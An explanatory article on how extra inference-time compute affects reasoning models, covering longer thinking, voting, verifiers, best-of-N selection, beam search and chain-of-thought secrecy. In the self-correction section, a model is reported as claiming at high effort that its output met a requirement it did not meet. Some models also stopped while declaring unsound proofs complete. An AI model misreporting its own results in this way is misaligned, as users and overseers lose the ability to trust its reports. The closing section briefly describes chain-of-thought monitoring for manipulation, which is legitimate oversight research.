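Sun and colleagues tested a strategy that starts at the lowest effort level and tries again at the highest only if an external check rejects the result. Throughout their tests, it solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, and usually cost less. On the command-line tasks, it raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% at 17.4% lower cost. Some of that gain comes from having a second attempt, and the method needs a reliable check. Letting the models choose their own effort level from the task description was not consistently better than choosing at random.

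### Extra thinking as a series of fresh tries

The simplest mathematical model of longer thinking divides it into blocks of equal length. Each block finds the solution with the same probability q, whatever happened in the blocks before. All K blocks then fail with probability (1 − q)^K, so the chance of success is

s(K) = 1 − (1 − q)^K.

If q is 0.2, the chance is 20% after one block, 36% after two, 59% after four and 83% after eight. Each doubling adds between 16 and 24 points, so the middle of this curve is also nearly straight on a logarithmic axis.

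Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes about seven times as much thinking on a single question, compared with 100 times on o1's graph. A test contains questions with very different values of q. The model solves the easy ones early and the hard ones much later, so average accuracy rises more gradually than accuracy on a single question.

The block model implies that one attempt of eight blocks is as likely to succeed as eight separate attempts of one block, because in both cases all eight blocks fail with probability (1 − q)^8. This can't be right if a long attempt builds on its earlier work.

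### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, therefore divide the solution of a problem into two stages. In each block, a model that has no workable strategy yet finds one with probability α. Once it has one, it completes the proof within ℓ blocks with probability ε(ℓ), counting the block in which it found the strategy. To succeed within K blocks, it has to find the strategy in some block k and finish in the blocks that remain:

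s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)^(k−1) ε(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding a strategy in each block (α = 0.2) and, once it has one, finishes within one block half of the time and within two blocks 90% of the time. Its chance of success in a single block is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. With two blocks, it can find the strategy in the first and finish by the end of the second (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18), or find it in the second and finish in that same block (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08). The total is 26%, whereas the simple block model predicts 19%. The two formulas would agree if the model always finished in the block where it found the strategy.

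Hasan and colleagues tested this on 57 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The model repeatedly criticised and revised its own proof in runs of up to eight blocks of 200,000 tokens each. They estimated q from 24 one-block attempts per problem. To measure the second stage separately, they gave the model a correct strategy in at most 25 words and recorded how long it took to complete the proof. They used these measurements to predict the results of 171 eight-block runs without the hint, three for each problem.

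With the strategy given as a hint, GPT-5.5 needed little time. It completed 162 of 171 proofs within one block and 168 within eight. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 within one block and 153 within eight, so extra time helped it considerably even with the hint. The table gives the typical error of each prediction, in solved runs out of 171.

| Model | Simple block model | Two-stage model |
|---|---|---|
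| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.16 | 2.87 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.26 | 6.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.96 | 3.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.40 | 3.66 |

The two-stage model fits Opus, which takes time to carry out its strategy, clearly better than the simple formula does. For the GPT models, the simple formula fits about as well or slightly better. Neither fits Muse, a model from Meta, particularly well. The theory assumes that it doesn't matter when a model finds its strategy, but Muse succeeded in 34 of 71 runs when it got a hint at the start and in only 17 when the hint came after three blocks of failed work. For the other models, the timing made almost no difference.

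These curves cannot fall, because Hasan and colleagues count a run as solved if the proof was correct at the end of any block, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Their data are therefore evidence about how often longer thinking finds a correct proof, but not about how often it loses one.

### Whether errors have to compound

According to a well-known argument, long chains of reasoning must fail. If each step has a 0.999 probability of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,000 steps are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps, it is about 1 in 22,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes the argument to 2023 work by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and by Dziri and colleagues.

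The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on two doubtful premises. One is that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. Suppose instead that half of all chains have no errors and the other half have an error rate of 0.002 per step. The average rate is still 0.001, but 57% of chains are now free of errors, because the errors are concentrated in the other half. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that errors also cluster within a chain, at a small number of key tokens where the model makes a real choice. A chain of 1,000 tokens would almost never be right if every token had a 1% risk of error, but it would be right 61% of the time if only 50 of them carried that risk.

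The other premise is that a mistake can never be corrected. Suppose a chain on the right track goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each step, and a chain that has gone wrong recovers with probability 0.02 at each step. The share of chains on the right track, c, then settles at the level where as many chains recover as go wrong at each step. At that level, 0.001 × c = 0.02 × (1 − c), so c is about 95%. The share is at this level after 1,000 steps and remains there after 10,000.

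Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely, since the model reads its mistakes back as part of the text. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with the approximation

q_t ≈ q(1 + c)^(t−1),

where q_t is the chance of an error at step t, q is the chance when everything before it is right, and c is the strength of the effect. With q and c both at 0.001, the error rate at step 1,000 is 2.7 times the initial one. The paper offers this only as an intuition and does not fit it to data. The effect leaves the 37% for a flawless chain unchanged, because it begins with the first mistake, but it makes recovery harder.

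Errors do appear to compound on long mechanical tasks. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) had five R1-Distill models add up lists of numbers, match brackets, find parities and look up items in lists. The chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially with the size of the problem. On the addition task, the decline was about what one would expect if each extra number carried a 3.7% risk of error for the smallest model (1.5 billion weights) and 0.3% for the largest (70 billion).

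In that experiment the chains were longer because the problems were bigger. Raising the effort level doesn't change the problem, and the extra steps may be checks or second attempts that the answer doesn't depend on. So the exponential decline in accuracy as problems grow doesn't imply that thinking longer about the same problem lowers accuracy.

### How well models correct themselves

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tested directly whether models hold on to right answers. They gave mathematics problems to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Every 512 tokens, they copied the chain of thought so far, ended the thinking in the copy and made the model answer, while the original chain continued. They found 379 points at which the model had a right answer, and had it continue thinking from each point four separate times.

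In 348 cases, all four continuations ended with the right answer. Across all the points, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and most of the losses came from a few problems.

The researchers then inserted a false correction at 90 of these points, telling the model that it had made an error and the answer was a different number. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, 32.2% were right. When they let the model continue, 93.6% of the final answers were right, close to the 94.4% without the insertion. Even a very small model can therefore recover from a planted mistake, at least on problems it has already solved. It may have more difficulty with mistakes that come from misunderstanding a problem.

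The olympiad runs provide some evidence of this. A model could stop early if it had completed at least ten rounds and found no gap in its proof twice in a row. Muse stopped this way in 38 of 171 runs without a hint, even though it had no valid proof at the end of any block. GPT-5.4 did the same in 22 runs, Opus in four and GPT-5.5 in none.

More checking doesn't always help, because a model may check the wrong thing. On tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort, Sun and colleagues counted an average of 6.6 verification steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. In one command-line task, GPT-5.6-sol passed at low effort. At its highest effort, it reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's test found that it did not.

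### Tasks where longer thinking lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they think. In one almost trivial example, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities or a piece of code, and asks for the number of fruits, which is always two.

Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right when it didn't reason first. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractions and to about 80% with code. Its reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant details. OpenAI's o3 was less easily distracted, but had trouble with trivial questions worded like famous puzzles, such as the birthday paradox. It did better when extra distractions made the puzzle harder to recognise.

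In another task, the models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was by far the best predictor. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which had little to do with the real grades. Including a few example students with their grades in the prompt largely solved the problem.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out such failures, and found no similar decline on standard arithmetic tests. Their results, from 2025 models, show that longer thinking can reduce accuracy, but give little indication of how often this happens in normal use.

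*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) asked six models for an answer at successive points in their reasoning. Averaged over the benchmarks, final accuracy was 5.64 to 13.40 points below its peak, though picking the highest of many noisy estimates exaggerates this gap. Zhou and colleagues calculated a smaller gain from stopping every chain of reasoning at the best moment, as someone who knew the right answers could. Accuracy rose by only 1.8 points for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 2.5 points for one with 7 billion, although the chains used 39% fewer tokens.

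No practical stopping rule can do as well as that, partly because predicting whether a chain will end in a right answer isn't enough to decide whether to stop it. Suppose two chains each have a 50% chance of ending right, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping now would raise the chance of a right answer in the first chain and lower it in the second. Of the 44 practical rules and settings that Zhou and colleagues tried on the smaller model, none improved accuracy while saving tokens.

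### Hard questions attract long chains

Long chains are often wrong because models tend to produce them on harder questions. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, found that token use rises roughly exponentially with question difficulty. Comparing short and long chains across a whole test therefore also compares easy questions with hard ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites an earlier finding that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones. Differences in difficulty could produce such a gap even if every extra token had helped.

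The same effect can distort graphs of accuracy against budget. Zhou and colleagues give an example with four chains, three of which have the right answer. Two of those three finish, leaving one right chain and one wrong chain still running. Accuracy among unfinished chains has then dropped from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

They separate the two effects exactly. Let A(T) be 1 if the answer after T tokens is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let M(T) be the average of A(T) over all chains that are at least T tokens long. For a larger budget T′,

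M(T′) − M(T) = [average change from A(T) to A(T′) in chains that reach T′] + [average A(T) in chains that reach T′ − average A(T) in chains that reach T].

The first bracket compares the same chains at two moments, and the second measures the effect of the other chains finishing and dropping out. For the smaller model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that continued improved by 8.5 points, but the departure of the finished ones lowered the average by 16.8 points. Six models from three families showed the same pattern, although the largest had only 8 billion weights.

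Researchers have to set the length of a model's reasoning themselves to isolate the effect of length. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) did this by repeatedly appending "Wait", in some tests until the chain reached an exact number of tokens. Hasan and colleagues cite it as evidence that continued reasoning can stop improving results or make them worse.

Gema and colleagues compared two ways of studying reasoning length. In one set of tests, they asked for more or less reasoning in the prompt. In the other, they left the length up to the model, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning. The ranking compares answers to the same question, but a chain of reasoning may still be long because it went wrong.

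This seems to have happened with DeepSeek-R1 on the counting task. With five mathematical distractions, its shortest answers were right 70% of the time and its longest only 30%, but asking for longer reasoning did not cause such a drop. Opus 4 did worse with longer reasoning both when it chose the length and when the prompt asked for more, which is better evidence that the additional reasoning was itself harmful. On logic puzzles in which the solver works out who lives where from clues, accuracy fell consistently with length only when the models chose the length. Tests that impose the length are still imperfect, because a prompt that demands a lot of thought may suggest that the question is harder than it looks.

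### Why no theorem makes accuracy rise with length

A larger token budget never hurts a model with ideal weights, because the model can still produce the same chain and stop at the same point. The theorems about what transformers can compute concern such weights, so in those theorems a model with more tokens can always compute at least as much.

A trained model doesn't necessarily stop reasoning at the right point. Proving that its accuracy rises with length requires assuming that it never replaces a right answer with a wrong one, or at least that it does so less often than the reverse. The block model uses the stronger assumption, since it treats any success as final. Zhou and colleagues' small model violated that assumption at 31 of the 379 points, and Opus 4's average accuracy on the counting task fell with length, so even the weaker assumption doesn't hold in general.

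Sun and colleagues note that developers create effort levels in training largely through rewards that depend on output length, and that nothing in these rewards ensures that a higher level does at least as well on every task. A system can avoid losing right answers by keeping each answer until a check rejects it, but only if the check never rejects a right answer.

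## Drawing many attempts and choosing among them

A model that keeps thinking about one attempt can abandon a right answer. Separate attempts can't affect one another, but they require a way to choose which answer to return. In OpenAI's tests on the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common of 64 answers was used, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts.

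Voting helped much less on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%. On the biology questions, the vote scored slightly lower than a single attempt, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

At the 2024 programming olympiad, the version of o1 with extra programming training scored 213 points by submitting 50 carefully selected programs per problem. Submitting 50 at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. The contest's own tests in effect replaced the selection step, so the model was writing much better programs than the system could identify by itself.

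### o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

In December 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, took repeated attempts much further with a preview of o3. On 100 puzzles from the first version of the benchmark, the preview solved 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The token counts in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) come to about 56,000 per attempt in both runs, so all the extra computation went into more attempts. ARC Prize has since revised its cost estimates and now lists $26 per puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger.

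OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on some of the benchmark's public puzzles, and the o3 it later released was a different model. ARC Prize could only speculate about how the preview worked, but suspected that it searched over chains of thought, guided by a model that evaluated them.

By early 2026, the cost per puzzle had fallen to about $12 with GPT-5.2, largely because the newer system ran fewer attempts in parallel. ARC Prize has also introduced harder versions of the puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the competition results of 4 December 2026, with a top score of 91.25%.

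ARC-AGI-3 puts the model into interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that runs the model. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The alternative, a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning state and condenses long conversations. As described, the two harnesses differ in what information they retain, not in how many attempts the model makes.

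### The chance that at least one attempt is right

Pass@k follows the same formula as longer thinking treated as a series of fresh tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one right answer, and 50 attempts give 99.5%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is reasonable when the same model starts afresh each time. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) compared five sessions of 256 attempts per problem and found that a problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce.

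A benchmark contains problems with different success rates p_1 to p_M, and its pass@k is the average over all of them:

pass@k = (1/M) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k].

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that putting the average success rate into the formula for a single problem overestimates the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If a model solves half the problems 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average success rate is 25.5%. For ten attempts, the formula gives 95%, but the true figure is 55%, because ten attempts solve nearly all the easy problems but only about a tenth of the hard ones.

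*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

As with longer thinking, uneven difficulty spreads out the gains, so pass@k can keep rising slowly over thousands of attempts. On a single problem, doubling the attempts squares the chance of failure, for example from 10% to 1%. But if the problems' success rates per attempt, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts then leave 10% of the problems unsolved, 19 leave 5%, and 99 leave 1%, so each doubling only about halves the failures. Progress is even slower with a larger share of very hard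 problems, and more attempts don't help at all on a problem with p = 0.

When a user receives one answer, a correct attempt helps only if the system returns it. The table compares pass@k with majority-vote accuracy. The MATH figures come from Iyengar, and the rest come from Bay and Yearick.

| Model and benchmark | Attempts per problem | At least one attempt right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
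| Llama-3-70B on GSM8K | 10,000 | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3-8B on GSM8K | 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B on MATH | 10,000 | 98% | about 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500 | 256 | 88% | 45% |

### What a majority vote converges to

A majority vote needs no verifier, but it does need final answers that the system can match with each other, such as numbers.

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, with enough attempts, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. Suppose the probability of that answer exceeds the next highest by a gap Δ. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as the number of attempts grows. Once every share is less than Δ/2 away from its probability, the most probable answer must be ahead. The proof does not depend on whether that answer is correct, so the vote's accuracy on a question tends to 100%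 if the most probable answer is right and to 0% if it is wrong. If two answers are tied for most probable, each wins half the time.

Take a question with two possible answers, where the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The vote is right if more than half of the attempts are:

| Attempts | Right answer at 60% | Right answer at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

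A user who sees 60 of 101 attempts agree therefore can't tell which column applies. The agreement shows what the model tends to answer.

According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), the number of attempts needed to identify the top answer reliably is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is that answer's lead. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed.

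When many answers are possible, the right one can win with far less than half the votes if the wrong attempts are scattered among different answers. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but its most common answer was right on 45%. Bay and Yearick found that the vote's accuracy had nearly stopped improving after about 64 attempts.

As the number of votes grows, voting can first raise a model's benchmark score and then lower it. If a model answers half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, one attempt scores 65% on average. Three votes raise this to 66.2%, because the gain on the easier questions outweighs the loss on the harder ones. The score falls to 62.3% with 11 votes and 51% with 101. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) proves that, for some mixes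 of question difficulty, the score can switch between rising and falling infinitely many times as votes are added.

### How far to trust an accepted answer

A verifier that accepts or rejects each attempt can rescue a right answer that the model gives only rarely. Three probabilities determine how well this works on a given problem:

- p, that an attempt is right
- t, that the verifier accepts a right attempt
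- f, that the verifier accepts a wrong one

Suppose p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 100 are right, and the verifier accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 45 of the 900 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right in 90 of 135 cases, or 67%. In general, the precision of an accepted answer is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Whether the system returns the first accepted answer or a random one from all those accepted, it draws from the same mixture of 90 right answers to 45 wrong ones. More attempts only make it more likely that the verifier accepts at least one answer. An attempt passes with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f, here 0.135, so the chance of returning a right answer after N attempts is the precision times 1 − (1 − s)^N.

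| Attempts | At least one is right | System returns a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 67% |

With a single attempt, the verifier slightly lowers accuracy, because it sometimes rejects a right answer and the system has no other to return. Iyengar measured a larger loss of this kind with an agent that fixes software bugs, where filtering single attempts through a language model lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

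Improving precision requires a better verifier or a better model. If f falls from 0.05 to 0.005, precision rises from 67% to 95%. If f is zero, as it nearly is for a proof checker, every accepted answer is right. On a harder problem with p = 0.01 and the original verifier, precision is only 15%, so accepted answers are least reliable on the problems that need many attempts.

This makes precision across a set of problems fall as attempts increase, even though precision on each problem stays constant. For example, a system might attempt one problem with p = 0.5 and another with p = 0.01, using the same verifier for both. After one attempt at each, most accepted answers come from the easier problem, and 86% of accepted answers are right. After many attempts, the system has an accepted answer for both problems, and on average 55% of these answers are right.

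The same thing can happen when developers use accepted answers as training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) notes that drawing more samples gives wrong solutions to very hard problems more chances to pass the verifier and enter the data.

### The dispute over weak models and many tries

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used this limit to argue that a weak model cannot be expected to match a strong one simply by making more attempts. They had models write short programs for the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks and used the benchmarks' ordinary tests as the verifier. They then used much larger sets of tests to check which of the accepted programs were correct.

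Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger ones. For several models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. Those models can't match GPT-4o's accuracy by this method, however many attempts are drawn.

They also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does damage. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8, and returning nothing earned 0. Even when no points were deducted for computation, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero. Models tend to find a program that passes the tests within a few attempts on easier problems, so later attempts mostly add answers to hard problems, where programs that pass are often wrong.

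This evidence comes from simple tasks and 2024 models, and much of the effect comes from a minority of tasks with poor tests. Iyengar has since confirmed a related pattern on the same two benchmarks and a collection of contest problems: wrong programs from stronger models pass the tests more often. On HumanEval, f rises from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

This is consistent with the finding about weaker models, because f is the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues looked at the share of passing programs that are wrong. If every right program passes, a model that is right 10% of the time, with f = 1.5%, will have 88% of its passing programs right. For a model that is right 87% of the time, with f = 31%, the figure is 96%. The stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, but it writes far fewer of them.

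For verifiers that give a score, a developer can correct for this by raising the threshold. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 reward models, networks trained to rate answers, let through more wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models at a fixed threshold. When Iyengar instead set the threshold separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

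### Asking more judges

Where no tests exist, another language model often acts as the judge. Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces errors only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data from MATH-500, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the system's accuracy hardly changed.

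On the science questions of GPQA, the nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one call. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64. With unlimited attempts, extra calls improve precision on a problem exactly when they lower the ratio f/t, and they reduce precision when they raise that ratio.

Combining different kinds of verifiers can do better. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced Weaver, which merges the ratings of several weak verifiers and came closer to pass@k than the methods it was compared with. But in Iyengar's tests, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500 and only about 43% of the time on GPQA, where a single judge call achieved 46% to 49%.

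Iyengar proposes using a small pilot to choose the procedure. Developers draw some attempts at problems with known answers and measure p, t and f. Procedures chosen this way came within 0.8 points of the best available choice on new problems. Fixed rules, such as always using the strongest model or always asking nine judges, each fell at least 2.5 points short of the best choice in at least one case. The pilot problems have to resemble the later ones, and their answers have to be known.

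### Why the highest score can mislead

The scores in best-of-N usually come from a reward model. Whether a second attempt helps depends on q, the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. With two attempts, the system succeeds if both are right, or if one is right and scores higher:

p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

This is higher than p, the success rate of one attempt, exactly when q is more than 1/2, so even a mediocre reward model helps at first.

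With thousands of attempts, only the very highest scores matter. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a comparison between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). A wide spread therefore raises the highest score more as n grows, while the contribution of the mean stays fixed.

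Suppose right answers have a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. At n = 10, the approximation gives a top score of 5.1 for right answers and 4.3 for wrong ones. At n = 90, both are 6. At n = 10,000, the best wrong answer leads by 8.6 to 7.3. In general the crossover comes near

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where c stands for correct answers and w for wrong ones. Accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero if right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread. If right answers have the wider spread, accuracy tends to 100%, though more slowly than pass@k does.

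The formula gives only a rough scale. It ignores how common right answers are, and small changes in the scores can move the crossover a long way. If the means in the example were 6 apart instead of 3, the crossover would come at about 66 million attempts. Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that fits two bell curves to the scores of the attempts so far and assumes that the higher-scoring one belongs to the right answers. The rule needs no answer key, but its assumption fails if the reward model prefers wrong answers on average. Their tests on artificial data and real reward-model scores were consistent with the theory.

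### Coverage and a corrected algorithm

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming bell curves. They measure a reward model by ε², its average squared error on the answers that the language model typically gives. An error on a rare answer hardly affects this average, but best-of-N tends to select rare answers that the reward model overrates.

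Suppose one wrong answer appears once in 1,000 attempts and the reward model gives it the top score. Best-of-N returns that answer 1% of the time with ten attempts, 63% with 1,000, and over 99% with 5,000.

The other quantity in their analysis is coverage, C, which measures how rarely the model produces the answers one would like to get. If the ideal response is one particular answer that the model gives once in 50 attempts, C is 50. With true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, they prove that the expected loss compared with the ideal is at most about

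C log(1/ε)/N + √(N ε²),

leaving out constant factors, once N is somewhat larger than C. The first term shrinks as more attempts make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The second grows because they also turn up more answers that the reward model overrates. For some problems the loss really does grow in this way.

Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N can fall short of what the reward model allows. Its guaranteed loss is about (Cε²)^(1/3), whereas the theoretical limit for any method is about √(Cε²). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, these values are about 0.1 and 0.03.

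Their corrected algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the limit up to a constant factor by not always returning the top-scoring answer:

1. It draws N answers and scores them.
2. It finds a cutoff λ for which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these answers is 1. The developer sets β, which controls how cautious the algorithm is.
3. It draws new answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to max(0, (score − λ)/β), returning the first one it accepts.

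The chance that an answer is returned is then capped at a multiple of how often the model gives it. With β = 0.1 and a large N, that multiple is at most 11, so the overrated answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts would be returned about 1% of the time, however large N becomes.

For a fixed β, the theorem gives an upper bound on the loss that holds for every sufficiently large N. It doesn't guarantee that accuracy rises with each extra attempt, and the best β depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know. On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N with one reward model rose and then fell as N grew, while the new algorithm's accuracy did not fall.

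### Penalizing unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that algorithm too conservative because it holds back every unusual answer, including good ones. Their method still returns the highest-scoring answer, but first subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers on which the reward model is likely to be unreliable.

To find these, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. Its predictions are accurate for answers like those in its training data and poor for unusual ones, so the size of its error serves as the penalty. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B at the best number of attempts and at 512. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K.

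| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model minus penalty | Lowest penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline in every case but did not eliminate it. On the last two benchmarks, returning the most typical answer worked better than also using the reward model's scores. Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps, but only in a simplified setting where an answer's true quality is a linear function of its features and several other conditions hold.

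### Searching over unfinished attempts

Dropping bad openings early matters most for long answers. If the model picks the right token with probability 1/2 at each of 20 steps, about one complete attempt in a million gets all 20 right.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses beam search, a common method that keeps a fixed number of partial answers. At each step, it draws N next tokens for each partial answer, estimates each token's probability from how often it was drawn, and keeps the extended answers that are most probable overall under the model. A reward model scores only the finished answers.

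Here coverage, C, is 1 divided by the probability of the right next token. He and colleagues construct a case in which ordinary beam search loses the right answer at least half the time unless N, the number of draws per opening at each step, exceeds C²/16. With C = 200, that threshold is 2,500 draws. Beam search fails here because it overestimates very improbable tokens that happen to be drawn. A token that turns up once in 1,000 draws gets an estimated probability of 1/1,000, even if its true probability is one in a million, and enough of these overestimated tokens can displace the right opening.

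To address this, they drop tokens whose share of the draws is below a threshold. The number of draws that suffices then grows roughly in proportion to C instead of C², and polynomially with the length of the answer. The guarantees for best-of-N, by contrast, can involve a number that grows exponentially with length. In their experiments, the filtered search did better than ordinary beam search, voting and best-of-N on hard problems, and also performed better on longer answers.

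However, the guarantee needs a strong assumption. The right opening must be more probable than every wrong opening of the same length, by an average margin of κ per token on a logarithmic scale. The right token is then the model's most probable one at every step, so always picking the most probable token would produce the right answer without any search. The theorem is nontrivial only because the search has to estimate the probabilities from samples. The required margin also grows with the length of the text. With κ = 0.01, the right token at step 1,000 must be about 22,000 times as probable as any alternative.

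He and colleagues show that some such assumption is necessary. Without it, a search that keeps one opening will in some cases discard the right one at least three quarters of the time, however many tokens it draws. Like a majority vote, a search guided by the model's own probabilities favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability.

### Running several models or agents

A system can also run different models in parallel, in case one succeeds where another fails. The benefit is limited because models often fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80. Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6 points from mixing the two, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

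Agents can work in the same way, each making a complete attempt at a task. R2E-Gym, an openly published system for repairing software, lets an agent try to fix the same bug several times, and a language model estimates the probability that each finished repair is correct. The best use of these estimates depends on the number of attempts. In Iyengar's tests, the planner did not use them when the agent had one attempt, set a low threshold for two, and raised it from four onwards.

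Developers don't have to fix the number of attempts in advance. A system can stop at the first accepted answer to a problem, since later ones are no more trustworthy, and use the remaining attempts on problems that have no accepted answer yet. In simulations based on contest programming data, this raised the share of problems solved by about half a percentage point. The gain was small because most of the problems were too hard for all three models tested.

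## Why reasoning models are called black boxes

People call a reasoning model a black box for two reasons. Its developer may withhold information such as the chain of thought, the weights or the training method. And even someone with access to all of these may be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer, because its computation consists of billions of unlabeled multiplications. The developer can release the information whenever it likes, but explaining the computation requires research.

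### What developers keep back

In September 2024, OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding o1's raw chain of thought. It wanted the option of monitoring the chain, for instance to look for signs that the model was manipulating the user. Monitoring only works if the model can write freely, so OpenAI said it could not train the chain to comply with its policies or to please users. It did not want to show users the unfiltered text that might result. The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Competitors could train their own models on visible chains, and the s1 experiment showed that a model can learn to reason from only 1,000 example chains.

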